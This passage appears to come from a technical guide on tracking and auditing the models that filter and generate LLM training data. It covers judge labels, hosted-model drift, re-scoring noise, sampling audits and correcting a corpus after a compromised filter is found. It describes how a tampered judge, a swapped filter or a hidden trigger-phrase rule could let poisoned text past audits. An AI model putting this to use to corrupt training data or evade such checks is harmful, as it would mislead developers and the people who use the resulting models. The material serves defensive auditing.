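The record also has to cover models that never processed most of the corpus. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) give an example in *GAPERON*, which describes a family of French and English models from the French research institute Inria. They used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters as a judge to label 250,000 documents from an English web corpus and 250,000 from a French one as low, medium or high quality, then trained a small multilingual classifier on those labels.

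The classifier ran on 32 AMD MI250 processors and scored 20,000 documents per second, reading at most 512 tokens of each. The English corpus of 6.5 billion documents took about 2,800 GPU hours, or less than four days. The French corpus took about 800 GPU hours for a reported one billion documents, nearly twice what that speed implies, so anyone planning a similar run should allow extra GPU time. Altogether, the classifier produced about 15,000 scores for every label from the judge. The team used the scores to decide which documents to keep and how often each would appear in training.

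If someone had tampered with the judge so that it gave low ratings to pages critical of a certain company, the classifier would have learned to do the same, and all 7.5 billion of its scores would have come from a filter trained on corrupted labels. The classifier's digest would still be correct, because the file is the one the team trained, and the score records would correctly identify that file.

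The classifier's test results would not expose the fault either. It chose the expected label for 81% of 10,000 test documents. But the judge had supplied the expected labels, so the figure measures how well the classifier imitates the judge, and a classifier that perfectly copied a corrupted judge would score 100%.

A judge's prompt can skew the scores even if nobody has tampered with the model. Godey and colleagues hid 35 questions from AI benchmarks among 99,965 web pages and had four public classifiers rank them all. The classifier that selected web text for OLMo 2 placed every question from two of the three benchmarks in the top 5%. If such questions had leaked onto the web, a pipeline that kept only the top 5% would make them about 20 times more common in its corpus. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked the questions highly, while Gaperon's did not noticeably favour them. The researchers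 think these two classifiers differed because the FineWeb-Edu judge was told to look for educational value, while their own judge looked for general quality. The classifiers differ in other ways too, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the prompt.

A team that trains its own filter can record the chain in a single training record with these entries:

- The manifest digest of the judge, and the digest of its complete prompt
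- The identifiers of the documents it labelled, with its raw answer for each
- The code, settings and random seed that the team used to train the filter
- The manifest digest of the finished filter

The record of each scoring run already contains the filter's manifest digest. A developer who learns that a judge was faulty can search the training records for filters trained on its judgments, then use their manifest digests to find the runs in which those filters scored documents.

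The raw answers should include probabilities where the judge provides them. Godey and colleagues saved the probability of each token in the judge's answer, so they can later move the boundaries between low, medium and high, as with raw scores. Saved probabilities do not help if the judge itself was wrong. The team then needs new labels, a new filter and a second scoring run, which would take about 3,600 GPU hours at Gaperon's scale, plus labelling time.

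For a downloaded judge, the provenance chain usually ends at the judge's digest. The publisher may have trained the judge on text from another model, but the developer rarely has any record of that.

### When there is no file to check

A developer can't pin, hash or mirror the files of a hosted judge, such as the GPT-4o model that labelled documents for Meituan's filter. The developer sends a request to the provider's servers and gets back text and whatever the provider chooses to report about the model.

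#### Dated names and retirement

A dated model name is the closest equivalent to a pinned revision. For example, `gpt-5-2025-08-07` refers to a fixed version, which OpenAI calls a snapshot, from August 2025. Other names can point to different versions over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 24 November 2026 the company updated `chat-latest`, which points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and states that it will update the underlying snapshot regularly. A team that labelled documents with `chat-latest` throughout November would have mixed judgments from at least two versions.

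A developer who uses a dated model name has to trust the provider not to change the model behind it. Unlike a commit identifier, the name does not depend on the model's files, so it could stay the same when the model changes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists silent updates behind an unchanged name among the reasons a hosted model's answers vary.

The name in the request may not identify the version. In an example from Microsoft's *reproducible output*, a guide to using OpenAI models on the Azure cloud platform, the request has to contain the name the customer chose for the deployment. If someone later assigns that name to another version, the stored requests will not show the change. The developer should therefore also record the model version the deployment uses and the model name returned with each response.

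Dated snapshots are temporary. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialized variants, but notice for preview models may be as short as two weeks. It can retire any model sooner for safety or compliance reasons. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down `gpt-5-2025-08-07` on 11 December, 16 months after the date in the name. A corpus can easily stay in use longer than that. After the shutdown, a developer who doubts an old label can no longer rerun the same model, although OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity.

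A judge fine-tuned on OpenAI's platform also stops working when the company retires the judge's base model. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of its stored, reusable prompts for 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the text into their own code. After the shutdown, a generation record that contained only the identifier of such a prompt would no longer be enough to retrieve the prompt's text.

#### Provider fingerprints

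Some providers return a fingerprint with each response. OpenAI (2023) introduced a `system_fingerprint` field, defined as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings on its servers. If the value changes during a labelling job, the developer knows that the configuration has changed and can compare labels from before and after.

When the fingerprint changes, it does not show why. The provider may have installed a new model or only adjusted its servers, and a change to the customer's own request settings can also alter the value. The field may be empty, depending on the model and the interface. More importantly, the provider generates the value and the customer cannot check it, so a steady fingerprint is weak evidence that the model stayed the same.

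OpenAI introduced the fingerprint together with a seed setting, and promised only that output would be mostly consistent when both stayed the same. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI has deprecated the seed in its older chat interface and does not offer it in the newer one. Developers should record both values where they exist but not design a pipeline that depends on them.

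#### Stored requests and responses

The developer can keep every request and response, which takes only about 2 GB for 500,000 labelled pages of average length. Each entry should include the time, the model names in the request and the response, the fingerprint, the settings and the full answer. For a generator, the generation record is enough, because the response is already in the corpus and the developer can rebuild the request from the source document and the prompt template.

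If a developer suspects that a hosted model has changed, stored responses let them pick out the labels from a certain week, or have another judge label the same pages and compare the results. Stored responses alone do not reveal such a change. They remain usable after the model is retired, so a team can train a new filter on the old labels years later.

#### A probe set

A probe set is a fixed collection of inputs that the developer sends to the model every day to see whether its answers have changed. This is the only one of these methods that tests the model's behaviour directly, without relying on the provider's statements.

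The answers will vary a little even if nothing has changed. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which accuracy on the same test varied by more than ten percentage points between runs at temperature 0. They distinguish three standards of stability: identical output, a stable distribution of outputs, and a stable meaning. Requiring identical output is too strict for a hosted model and would cause constant false alarms. For a judge, the developer can compare the distribution of ratings and count the pages whose rating changed. For a generator, the developer can track measures such as the length of the texts, the share of refusals and how many facts from the source the texts keep.

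The developer first needs to know how much the ratings normally vary. Suppose a judge rates the same 500 probe pages every day, and in the first week an average of about 3% of the ratings, or 15 pages, differ from the saved ones. An alarm set at 27 differing pages would go off by chance about once a year, if the pages vary independently. If a new version of the model changes 8% of the ratings, or 40 pages, the alarm has about a 99% chance of going off on the first day.

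The probe pages will probably miss rare behaviour. If a tampered judge gives false ratings to one page in 10,000, there is only about a 5% chance that the 500 probe pages include one. Sending the same pages every day does not improve the odds. A daily probe also misses a change that starts and ends between two runs, or one that affects only some of the provider's servers. Scattering the probe pages among the real requests reduces this problem and makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognize them. Replacing some of the pages from time to time also helps.

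| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dated model name | Announced changes, because a new version gets a new name | Changes that the provider makes under the same name |
| Provider fingerprint | Changes that the provider reports | Unreported changes, and the nature of any change |
| Stored requests and responses | Differences between old and new labels, once someone compares them | Any change that nobody has a reason to look for |
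| Daily probe set | Changes that affect many answers, whether or not the provider reports them | Rare or brief changes |

### Proposals for signed outputs

A provider could remove much of this uncertainty by signing each response. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for these signatures. Each signature would cover the digests of the request and the response, the model's name and version, the digest of its weights, the time and a sequence number. The format addresses, among other threats, "silent substitution", in which a provider replaces a model with a less capable one to save money.

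With such signatures, a developer could attach proof to every label. Customers could not compute the digest of secret weights themselves, but they could check whether it had changed from one day to the next. A provider could still sign a false digest. To make this harder, the proposal includes a processor-generated report of what is running, so the customer would have to trust the hardware as well as the company. Providers would also remove old signing keys from their public list after a recommended grace period of 30 days, so a team that wants to verify its labels years later would need to save the keys along with the signatures.

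The proposal is an early-stage individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, and that version of the draft expired on 2 October 2026. Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system signed its outputs in a way that tied them to a specific model version.

Until providers offer this, a developer can limit how much a corpus depends on a hosted model by having a hosted judge label a sample, saving the labels, computing their digest and training its own filter on them. The provider's later changes do not affect those labels. This does not work for a hosted generator, because its output goes directly into the corpus. For large amounts of synthetic text, an open model that the developer can pin and mirror is safer, and the Hugging Face experiments suggest that a small one may be good enough.

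## Re-running a model to check stored scores

An intruder who controls a worker can falsify its score records. To check a record, someone has to load the mirrored files, score the same document again and compare the two scores. But a re-run may return 3.359375 where the record has 3.375, even if nobody has tampered with anything. A developer can treat a difference as evidence of tampering only after finding out how large harmless differences can be.

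### Why the same files can give different scores

A model calculates a score by adding up long lists of numbers. The processor rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16 (BF16), the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. If the processor adds the two small numbers first, the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078125. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds to 1, and so does the result of adding 0.0027. FP32, the standard 32-bit format, keeps more digits and gives the same total in both orders.

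A graphics processor (GPU) splits each long sum into parts and adds them in parallel. How the software splits the sum depends on the number and length of the documents in the batch, the type of GPU and the library versions. The same document can therefore get slightly different scores in a batch of 8 and a batch of 32.

These differences are mostly repeatable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports results identical to the last bit when the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work across GPUs stayed the same. Two GPUs of the same type gave matching results, and the text of the other documents in the batch did not affect them. Major library updates, however, shifted the model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

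Cankaya found that identical runs can still differ, because some routines for quantized models add partial results in whatever order they finish. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem on NVIDIA's H100, where a default attention routine gave different outputs for the same prompt even when that prompt was alone in the batch. Turning off the routine made all the runs identical. A developer can check for such routines by scoring the same batch several times before a run starts.

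Default settings can also make a run hard to repeat. One of NVIDIA's classifiers in NeMo Curator sorts documents by length, scores them in batches of 1,024 and does part of the calculation at lower precision. If an auditor later scores a random sample with the same settings, each page will share a batch with pages of different lengths, and the software may split the sums differently.

### From language models to small filters

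Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using five benchmarks in maths and programming. They set the temperature to zero, so each model always chose its most likely token. They ran the tests in 12 settings, one for each combination of GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32).

Changing the settings changed one reasoning model's answers to over 90% of a set of maths problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Its accuracy on a maths contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the BF16 settings and zero across the FP32 ones. Each of the contest's 30 questions is worth 3.3 points, so the 9-point figure probably overstates the effect on larger tests.

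Much of this instability comes from writing long answers, because one changed token affects every token after it. A filter reads a page once and returns a number, so errors can't build up in this way. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, tested whether the problem still affects text classifiers. They trained 180 small classifiers and changed one setting at a time. In FP32, changing the batch shape never changed a label. In BF16, it moved up to 56.7 percentage points of probability from one label to another, although labels changed mainly where the top two were nearly tied.

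Padding, the filler tokens that make all documents in a batch equally long, had a larger effect on some models. It changed about one in five labels from classifiers built like GPT-2, which had the padding at the start of the text. There, it moved the real words to later positions, which changed the model's input. Padding changed no labels from classifiers built like BERT, which had it at the end. The FineWeb-Edu classifier is of the BERT type, so this fault should not affect it.

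Number format also affects the results of other small models. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) reports that repeated runs of embedding models, which are close relatives of such filters, gave identical results within each number format, but BF16 results were about 11 times as far from FP32 results as FP16 results were. *UltraBERT-JEV* (2026) reports that storing one encoder's weights in BF16 changed its accuracy on a test by up to 8 points. A filter's noise still has to be measured on that filter.

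fastText filters, such as lid.176.bin, score one document at a time on a CPU, so batch size cannot affect their scores. But a different build of fastText may round differently.

### How many decisions change at a threshold

A page changes from kept to dropped, or the reverse, only if its score is closer to the threshold than the distance the re-run moves it. If the re-run moves scores by an amount δ, the share of pages close enough to cross is about the density of scores at the threshold times the size of δ. Averaging over all pages gives:

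**changed decisions ≈ N × f(t) × E|δ|**

Here N is the number of documents, f(t) is the density of scores at the threshold t, and E|δ| is the average size of the change. The estimate assumes that the density is roughly constant near the threshold. With 10 billion documents, a density of 0.1 per score point and an average change of 0.002, the estimate is 2 million changed decisions.

If upward and downward changes are equally common, about a million pages enter the corpus and about a million leave. The total number of pages kept hardly changes, so the exchange can't be detected from the total. In a pipeline like Olmo 3's, which ranks pages in tiers, pages also change places across every boundary between tiers.

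A developer can estimate the density by counting the stored scores within 0.05 of the threshold and dividing by 0.1 × N. They can estimate the average change by scoring a few thousand pages twice with different batch sizes.

An average change of 0.002 may be too low for a filter that runs in BF16. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a 500-million-parameter language model's outputs when it processed texts alone and in batches of 32. In BF16, about half of the values they tracked moved by at least one step, the smallest difference the format can represent. Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu scores have steps of 1/64 near the threshold. If half of the scores moved by one step, the average change would be about 0.008, and about 8 million decisions would change.

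Moving the threshold closer to 0 or 1 does not avoid the problem. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that noise changes probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 much more than those near 0 or 1. This is because the last step of the calculation, which converts the model's raw output to a probability, compresses both ends of the scale. But it also packs the pages' scores there closer together, so a smaller change still moves about as many pages across a threshold. Raw outputs are easier to compare because their noise is about the same size everywhere. The paper found similar noise in models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, so choosing a smaller filter is unlikely to help.

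### Ways to deal with the noise

The easiest remedy is a rule that the pipeline always builds the corpus from the original run's scores, which later runs can test but never replace. Harmless noise then cannot change the corpus between builds. The rule also preserves false scores, so it needs an accompanying audit.

Deterministic software removes some of the noise. Batch-invariant kernels are GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch, so a document gets the same result in any batch, but they can be slow. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured the deterministic modes of two popular programs for running language models and found that each token took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. With their own system, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal.

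A scoring run can use the simpler option of fixed batch shapes, because the developer chooses every batch in advance. If all batches have the same number of documents and the same padded length, ordinary kernels normally add the numbers in the same order each time. Qi and colleagues used fixed shapes to get identical outputs from language models, with only 0.5% to 0.8% more delay than normal batching. A developer can sort pages into a few fixed lengths to avoid padding every short page to 512 tokens. The guarantee applies to one type of GPU and one set of software versions, so the developer needs access to the same setup for the audit.

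If the original GPUs are no longer available, software may be able to imitate them. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces, bit for bit, the calculations a 4-billion-parameter model performs on several NVIDIA GPUs. Another approach is to replace rounded numbers with exact whole-number arithmetic. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic, and Verifiable Distributed Inference* (2026) got identical outputs this way on two families of processors. Neither approach is yet a standard feature of scoring tools.

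Higher precision makes the noise much smaller, even if the order of additions isn't controlled. In the tests by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batching changed the model's top choice at 320 of 32,640 positions in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The typical change was about 7,000 times smaller in FP32 than in BF16. If a filter improved by the same factor, the 2 million changed decisions would fall to about 300.

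Yuan and colleagues found that FP32 roughly doubled memory use and running time compared with BF16. The extra memory is not a problem for a filter with 110 million parameters, but doubling the 6,000 GPU hours that Hugging Face used for FineWeb-Edu would be expensive. The developer should also turn off TF32, a mode in which NVIDIA GPUs use fewer digits for calculations that are nominally in FP32.

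A tolerance band is useful when the audit has to run on different hardware. The auditor first checks that re-runs of the untampered filter stay within, say, 0.03 of the stored scores, then accepts any new score in that range. But an attacker could tamper with the filter so that it raised every score by 0.03. Every page would still pass the check, and the filter would let in about 30 million extra pages in the example above.

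The auditor can close most of this gap by averaging the signed differences, because random noise mostly cancels out. If single differences have a standard deviation of 0.01, the average over 3,000 pages has a standard error of about 0.0002, so a shift of 0.001 across all pages stands out.

For a new pipeline, it is best to treat the stored scores as authoritative, fix the batch shapes and use FP32 if the budget allows. A tolerance band is then needed only for audits on other hardware.

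### Checking generated text with DiFR

A generator's output is harder to check, because a re-run may not reproduce the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks the existing text token by token instead of generating it again.

For each token, the generator adds a random number to each candidate's score and picks the candidate with the highest total. An auditor with the same random seed can recreate those random numbers. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and the finished text to find which token the copy would have picked at each position. If that token matches the one in the text, the auditor records zero for the position. Otherwise, the auditor records the gap between the two tokens' totals, up to a maximum. Rounding usually causes only small gaps, while a different model or setting causes larger or more frequent ones. The auditor averages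 the recorded values and compares the average with those of honest runs.

More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. The method distinguished a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, fewer than a typical synthetic document contains. Subtler changes, such as storing some intermediate results in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A model also reads a finished text several times faster than it writes one, so an auditor can check a sample using much less computing time than it took to generate.

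The method works best when the auditor uses the same hardware and software as the original run. It could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in one of the three models when results from several types of GPU were pooled, but on matching hardware it detected that change within a few thousand tokens. A second version compares compressed copies of the model's internal values and needs only about two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, but the pipeline has to save those values while generating the text.

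The generation record already holds the seed, prompt and settings. The pipeline should also save the generator's exact output tokens for a random sample of texts. Later cleaning may remove words, and the trusted copy needs the original sequence.

Karvonen and colleagues tested wrong settings, quantized models and simulated bugs, but not generators with hidden behaviours. An auditor looking for an inserted false claim should check the largest gaps as well as the average, because a short insertion may barely change the average of a long text.

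If the pipeline puts several pages into one prompt, the judge's score records also need to show which pages were grouped together. *Judged in Company* (2026) found that regrouping the items changed 6% to 21% of verdicts, even where the judge was confident about an item on its own. A re-run has to use the same groups, or it will produce disagreements not caused by tampering.

### An audit procedure

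For a filter, a developer can combine three kinds of test in one procedure:

1. When the team approves a filter, score a reference set of about 2,000 pages from the mirrored files. Include many pages near the threshold. Repeat this on every type of GPU that the pipeline will use, and store the scores with the manifest.
2. Have each worker score the reference set before its first batch and after its last. With fixed batch shapes, every score should match exactly.
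3. Plant documents that the approved filter is known to reject among the ordinary input. If any of them pass, stop the run. Also plant some good pages that should pass, to detect a filter that drops too much.
4. Remove all planted documents by their identifiers before training, whatever the filter decided.
5. After the run, when the log already contains the digests of the score files, draw a random sample of records. Include several from each worker.
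6. Give the sample to someone who cannot change the pipeline. On a separate machine, that person checks the mirrored files against the manifest and scores the pages again with the settings in the run record.
7. Investigate every difference that exceeds the expected noise, and check the average difference for each worker.

The reference set works like the probe set for a hosted model, but the developer can require exact agreement because they control the files and the hardware. It also takes little compute. If 500 workers each score 2,000 pages twice, that adds 2 million pages to a run of 10 billion.

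Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known-malicious samples, which they call canary testing. The planted documents have to be ones that the approved filter rejects, because even a good filter lets some harmful text through. A developer who forgets to remove them afterwards may poison the corpus.

Like probe pages, planted documents should be hard to recognize. Otherwise, an intruder can send them to the real filter and everything else to a bad one. The random sample is the strongest protection, because nobody knows which pages it will contain until the scores are final. For this sample, the auditor needs the text of rejected pages as well as accepted ones. If the auditor has to fetch a page from the web archive again, they should check that the digest of its text matches the document identifier before scoring it.

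### Which substitutions an audit can find

If a fraction p of the records is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n records contains no wrong records is (1 − p)ⁿ. A sample of about 3/p records therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one.

| Wrong records among 10 billion | Fraction | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| All the records of one worker out of 500 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
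| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 250 | 1 in 40 million | 120 million |

If 3,000 records all match, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand are wrong, which still allows for almost 10 million wrong records. When a worker may have used the wrong model for all its pages, sampling each worker separately is more efficient, because a few pages from each are enough to detect this.

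Re-scoring a sample of 120 million pages can be practical for a small filter. At the speed of the Gaperon classifier, 32 GPUs could score that many pages in under two hours, and all 10 billion in about six days. If the auditor is concerned about poisoned text and the filter keeps a tenth of the pages, the auditor can sample only from the kept pages, which reduces the sample to 12 million. Samples of this size are impractical for a large judge or generator.

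Finding 250 documents also depends on how far their stored scores are from their true scores. At the rate in the earlier example, harmless noise alone would change about 24,000 decisions among 120 million pages. A planted page with a stored score of 4 and a true score of 1 would stand out from these, but a page that the attacker moved from just below the threshold to just above it would look like the pages affected by noise.

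How many records a substitution affects depends on the method. Replacing the weights with a retrained version slightly changes nearly every raw score. If batch shapes are fixed and the hardware matches, re-scoring the first few pages of the reference set should reveal the replacement. Detecting such small changes is the main practical benefit of exact reproducibility, since a tolerance band could hide them. A quantized copy or an older release would be just as easy to detect.

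An intruder can avoid detection by leaving the filter unchanged and adding a rule to the surrounding code that raises the scores only of pages containing a certain phrase. All other scores still match exactly, so an auditor who re-scores a sample will find the change only if the sample happens to include an affected page. Re-scoring every accepted page would expose the rule, provided the auditor runs code the intruder hasn't altered.

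If the filter was already malicious when the team approved it, a re-run from the mirrored files reproduces the bad scores exactly.

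## Tracing a compromised model and correcting the corpus

The warning about a filter that was malicious from the start may have to come from outside, for example from a security company or the filter's publisher. If the warning includes the SHA-256 digest of the bad file, a team with score records can find out which documents the filter scored and what the corpus would have contained with a sound one. The response has seven steps:

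1. Search the manifests for the bad file's digest, then search the run records for the digests of those manifests. This gives a list of scoring runs.
2. Freeze the corpus and everything the team will need to correct it.
3. List the documents that those runs scored.
4. Score the same documents again with a model the team trusts.
5. Compare the old and new decisions.
6. Rebuild the corpus from the first stage that the changes affect.
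7. Publish a new version of the corpus with a list of the changes.

### From a digest to a list of documents

The first search takes minutes, because even a large company has few manifests and runs compared with documents. It has to check the manifests because a run record holds only a digest of the whole manifest, and that digest changes if any file does. Two commits that differ only in their README have different manifest digests, but both may contain the bad weights. If the bad model was a judge, the list also has to include the runs of every filter trained on its labels.

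If an intruder replaced the model inside the company's own systems, the run records may be false. The team should therefore suspect every run on the affected machines since the earliest plausible date of the intrusion. It should also re-score a sample from the runs just before that date to check that the date is early enough.

Freezing the data prevents anyone from deleting it, overwriting it or starting a new training run on it. The team stops the jobs that use the bad model, blocks its digest in the internal mirror and suspends automatic deletion, which is easy to forget. If the text of rejected pages expires after a year, the team loses some pages it may want to restore on each day of the investigation. The team should also keep a copy of the bad model where no pipeline can load it, because investigators will want to run it.

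A list of identifiers can miss copies of the same text. One user on Hugging Face counted about 324 million different texts among the 1.28 billion documents of FineWeb-Edu, which is deduplicated only within each crawl. Each copy has its own Common Crawl identifier, so deleting one copy by its identifier leaves the others. Identifiers computed from the text avoid this problem.

### A worked correction

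The numbers in this example are invented. A team has scored 10 billion documents. Run 17 scored 3 billion of them with a compromised version of the filter and kept 300 million. The other 7 billion have scores from an earlier version, which the team has checked and still holds in its mirror. The team uses that version to score the 3 billion again, as run 61. It keeps 301 million, of which 296 million are the same:

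| | Clean version keeps | Clean version drops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad version kept | 296 million | 4 million | 300 million |
| Bad version dropped | 5 million | 2,695 million | 2,700 million |
| Total | 301 million | 2,699 million | 3,000 million |

The team removes the 4 million documents that only the bad version kept and restores the 5 million that only the clean version keeps. These 9 million changed decisions raise the number of accepted documents by only 0.3%, so the problem would have been hard to notice from the totals.

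This query finds the documents to remove:

```sql
SELECT bad.doc_id
FROM scores AS bad
JOIN scores AS clean ON clean.doc_id = bad.doc_id
WHERE bad.run_id = 17 AND bad.score > 2.5
  AND clean.run_id = 61 AND clean.score <= 2.5;
```

Swapping the two comparison signs gives the documents to restore. The conditions must match the filtering rule in the run records exactly. Here the rule requires a rounded score of 3 or more, and Python rounds 2.5 to 2, so a page with a score of exactly 2.5 fails. If the scores come in steps of 1/64, millions of pages may have exactly that score, and using `>=` by mistake would misclassify all of them.

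Scoring 3 billion documents takes about 1,300 GPU hours at the speed Godey and colleagues reported for their English corpus. Without run records, the team would have to score all 10 billion, which would take about 4,300 GPU hours. Godey and colleagues' French run was slower, so a cautious plan would allow nearly twice as many hours in both cases.

The 3,000 hours are a small saving for a company that trains large models. The team benefits more from knowing that a sound filter scored 7 billion of the documents, because it can leave those alone and keep using them while it investigates the rest.

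The earlier version is the best choice for the re-run because the rest of the corpus depends on it and the threshold still applies. If every version of the filter is suspect, the team has to score all 10 billion documents with a different filter and set a new threshold. It could choose the threshold that keeps a similar share of pages as before, then read some of the pages near the cut-off to check the result. The old share is only a rough guide, since the bad filter may have distorted it.

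### Removing 4 million documents to get rid of a few hundred

Most of the 4 million removed documents are probably harmless. If an attacker used the bad filter to let in 250 planted documents, those would make up one in 16,000 of the set, and someone who read 1,000 documents at random would have about a 6% chance of seeing at least one. Reading the whole set at a minute per document would take one person more than 30 working years, and a well-made planted document might look like any other.

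The readers also wouldn't know when to stop. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, assumes a defender who knows neither how many examples an attacker has changed nor which kind of attack it was, as is usual after a filter has failed. Removing all 4 million documents avoids this problem and discards 1.3% of what run 17 accepted, all of which the approved filter would have rejected anyway. The team should move the documents to restricted storage rather than destroy them, because examples of the planted text would help investigators work out what the attacker wanted.

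Two uncompromised versions of a filter will also disagree about borderline pages, which adds documents to both sets. In Godey and colleagues' comparison of their classifier with its judge, the judge rated 2,493 of 10,000 documents as high quality and the classifier rated 2,630, but only 1,930 documents received that rating from both. A team that kept only high-quality pages and replaced the classifier's decisions with the judge's would remove 700 documents and restore 563, with no attacker involved. Versions of one filter should agree much more closely than a judge and the small classifier that imitates it, but across 3 billion documents even a slight disagreement affects millions. With the density and average score changes used earlier for threshold noise, rounding noise would account for a further 600,000 to 2.4 million of the 9 million changed decisions.

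The size of the removed set is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Chance alone could move a count of 4 million up or down by about 2,000, so an extra 250 would not be noticeable. The size of each score change is more useful. In the Gaperon test, 1,820 of the 1,929 disagreements were between neighbouring labels, and only 109 were between low and high. As in an audit, pages whose scores differ greatly are the easiest to single out, so they are a sensible place to start reading.

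Planted text can also be among the 296 million documents that both versions kept. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested the classifier behind DCLM-baseline, a public web dataset, on text from Poison Fountain, a project that supplies corrupted text to AI crawlers. The classifier scored 42.6% of this text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. In tests of three published poisoning attacks, the survival rates of the poisoned text and its clean counterpart after filtering differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. The correction gives the corpus that the approved filter would have produced, which still includes anything that filter fails to catch.

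### If the rejected text is gone

If the team had kept only the 300 million documents that run 17 accepted, it could score them again in about 130 GPU hours and remove the same 4 million. But it could not restore the other 5 million, so run 17's part of the corpus would shrink to 296 million documents. If the attacker had built the filter to drop criticism of a certain company, that criticism would still be missing after the correction.

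A random 1% of the rejected text would contain about 50,000 of the 5 million. That is enough to estimate the loss and see which subjects it affected, but far too little to repair it. The team can fetch public web pages again, but it can't pick out the right 5 million in advance, because its only scores for the 2.7 billion rejected pages come from the bad filter. If the sample shows that most of the losses come from particular websites or subjects, the team can fetch those pages first.

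Other public datasets besides RedPajama-V2 also allow this kind of repair. FineWeb2, Hugging Face's multilingual dataset, includes the documents that its filters removed, according to the data company Kili Technology. Ai2's Dolma 3 Pool contains more than 9 trillion tokens from before the quality-based selection for Olmo 3, so a user who distrusts that quality filter can apply another. However, the pool excludes web pages that a language classifier had already discarded, so users can't recover those pages from it.

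### When the bad model is a generator

Re-running a filter on a page gives a second decision to compare with the first, but generating a new text doesn't show whether the old one was sound. If a compromised generator wrote 20 million texts, the team has to treat all of them as suspect, including those that read well and passed every filter.

The generation records help the team identify which texts are suspect. If someone altered the chat template on a certain day, the manifest digest changed too, so the run records distinguish texts generated before the change from those generated after it. The team also has to look for documents derived from the suspect texts and for filters trained on them.

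In principle, the team can clear a text if an approved generator produces exactly the same tokens from the same seed, prompt and settings. Few texts would pass, because rounding can change which token the generator chooses. If that happens at 1% of positions, only about one in 150 texts of 500 tokens will match throughout.

Removing everything from the affected runs and generating replacements is simpler. The records contain the source documents and prompts, so the new texts can cover the same material in the same formats. They will still differ from what the old generator would have written without the fault, and they need filtering and deduplication like any new data. Until they are ready, the original web pages can take their place in the mix.

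### Why the reversal is inexact

In most pipelines, later steps depend on which documents the filter let through, so a decision about one document can affect others. Correcting the corpus therefore takes more than swapping 4 million documents for 5 million.

#### Deduplication

Suppose the bad filter accepted a spam-filled copy of the guide to bicycle gears, and a sound filter accepted a cleaner copy from another crawl. The deduplication step treated them as near-copies and kept only the spam-filled one. When the correction removes that copy, the corpus is left without the guide, although both versions of the filter would have accepted the clean copy. Some of the 5 million restored documents will also be near-copies of pages already in the corpus, so the team has to deduplicate them before adding them.

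One changed decision can affect several other documents. A common method, MinHash, gives each document a short fingerprint and divides it into B bands of R values each. Two documents count as near-copies if at least one band is identical. For two documents that share a fraction J of their word sequences, the chance of this is:

**P = 1 − (1 − J^R)^B**

Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, which describes the dataset that FineWeb-Edu comes from, gives 14 bands of 8 values as its deduplication settings. With these settings, pages with 90% overlap almost always match, and pages with 75% overlap match about 77% of the time. A page may therefore match two others that don't match each other. If that page comes first, deduplication removes the other two, but if the filter rejects it before deduplication, both stay.

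Processing order also has a large effect on the corpus. Hugging Face described an experiment that compared all the crawls in FineWeb with one another, in a discussion with the user kimcando titled *Regarding to the newly updated indexes(writen as deduplication issues)*. The oldest crawl was processed last, so it kept only pages unlike any in the others, and most of those were nonsense or badly formatted. A corpus rebuilt in a different order will differ from the old one even if every filter decision is correct.

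A bad filter's effect on deduplication depends on where the filter sits in the pipeline. A bad quality filter influences which copy survives in Meituan's order, but not in Olmo 3's, where deduplication comes first. A bad language classifier can affect deduplication in both.

The team can undo these choices if it records the identifiers of each removed duplicate and the copy that replaced it. This takes 32 bytes per duplicate. For the 29 billion documents that deduplication removed in the Olmo 3 pipeline, the records would take about 930 GB, or $23 a month at the storage price used earlier. The text of the duplicates also has to be available, if only in the original archive.

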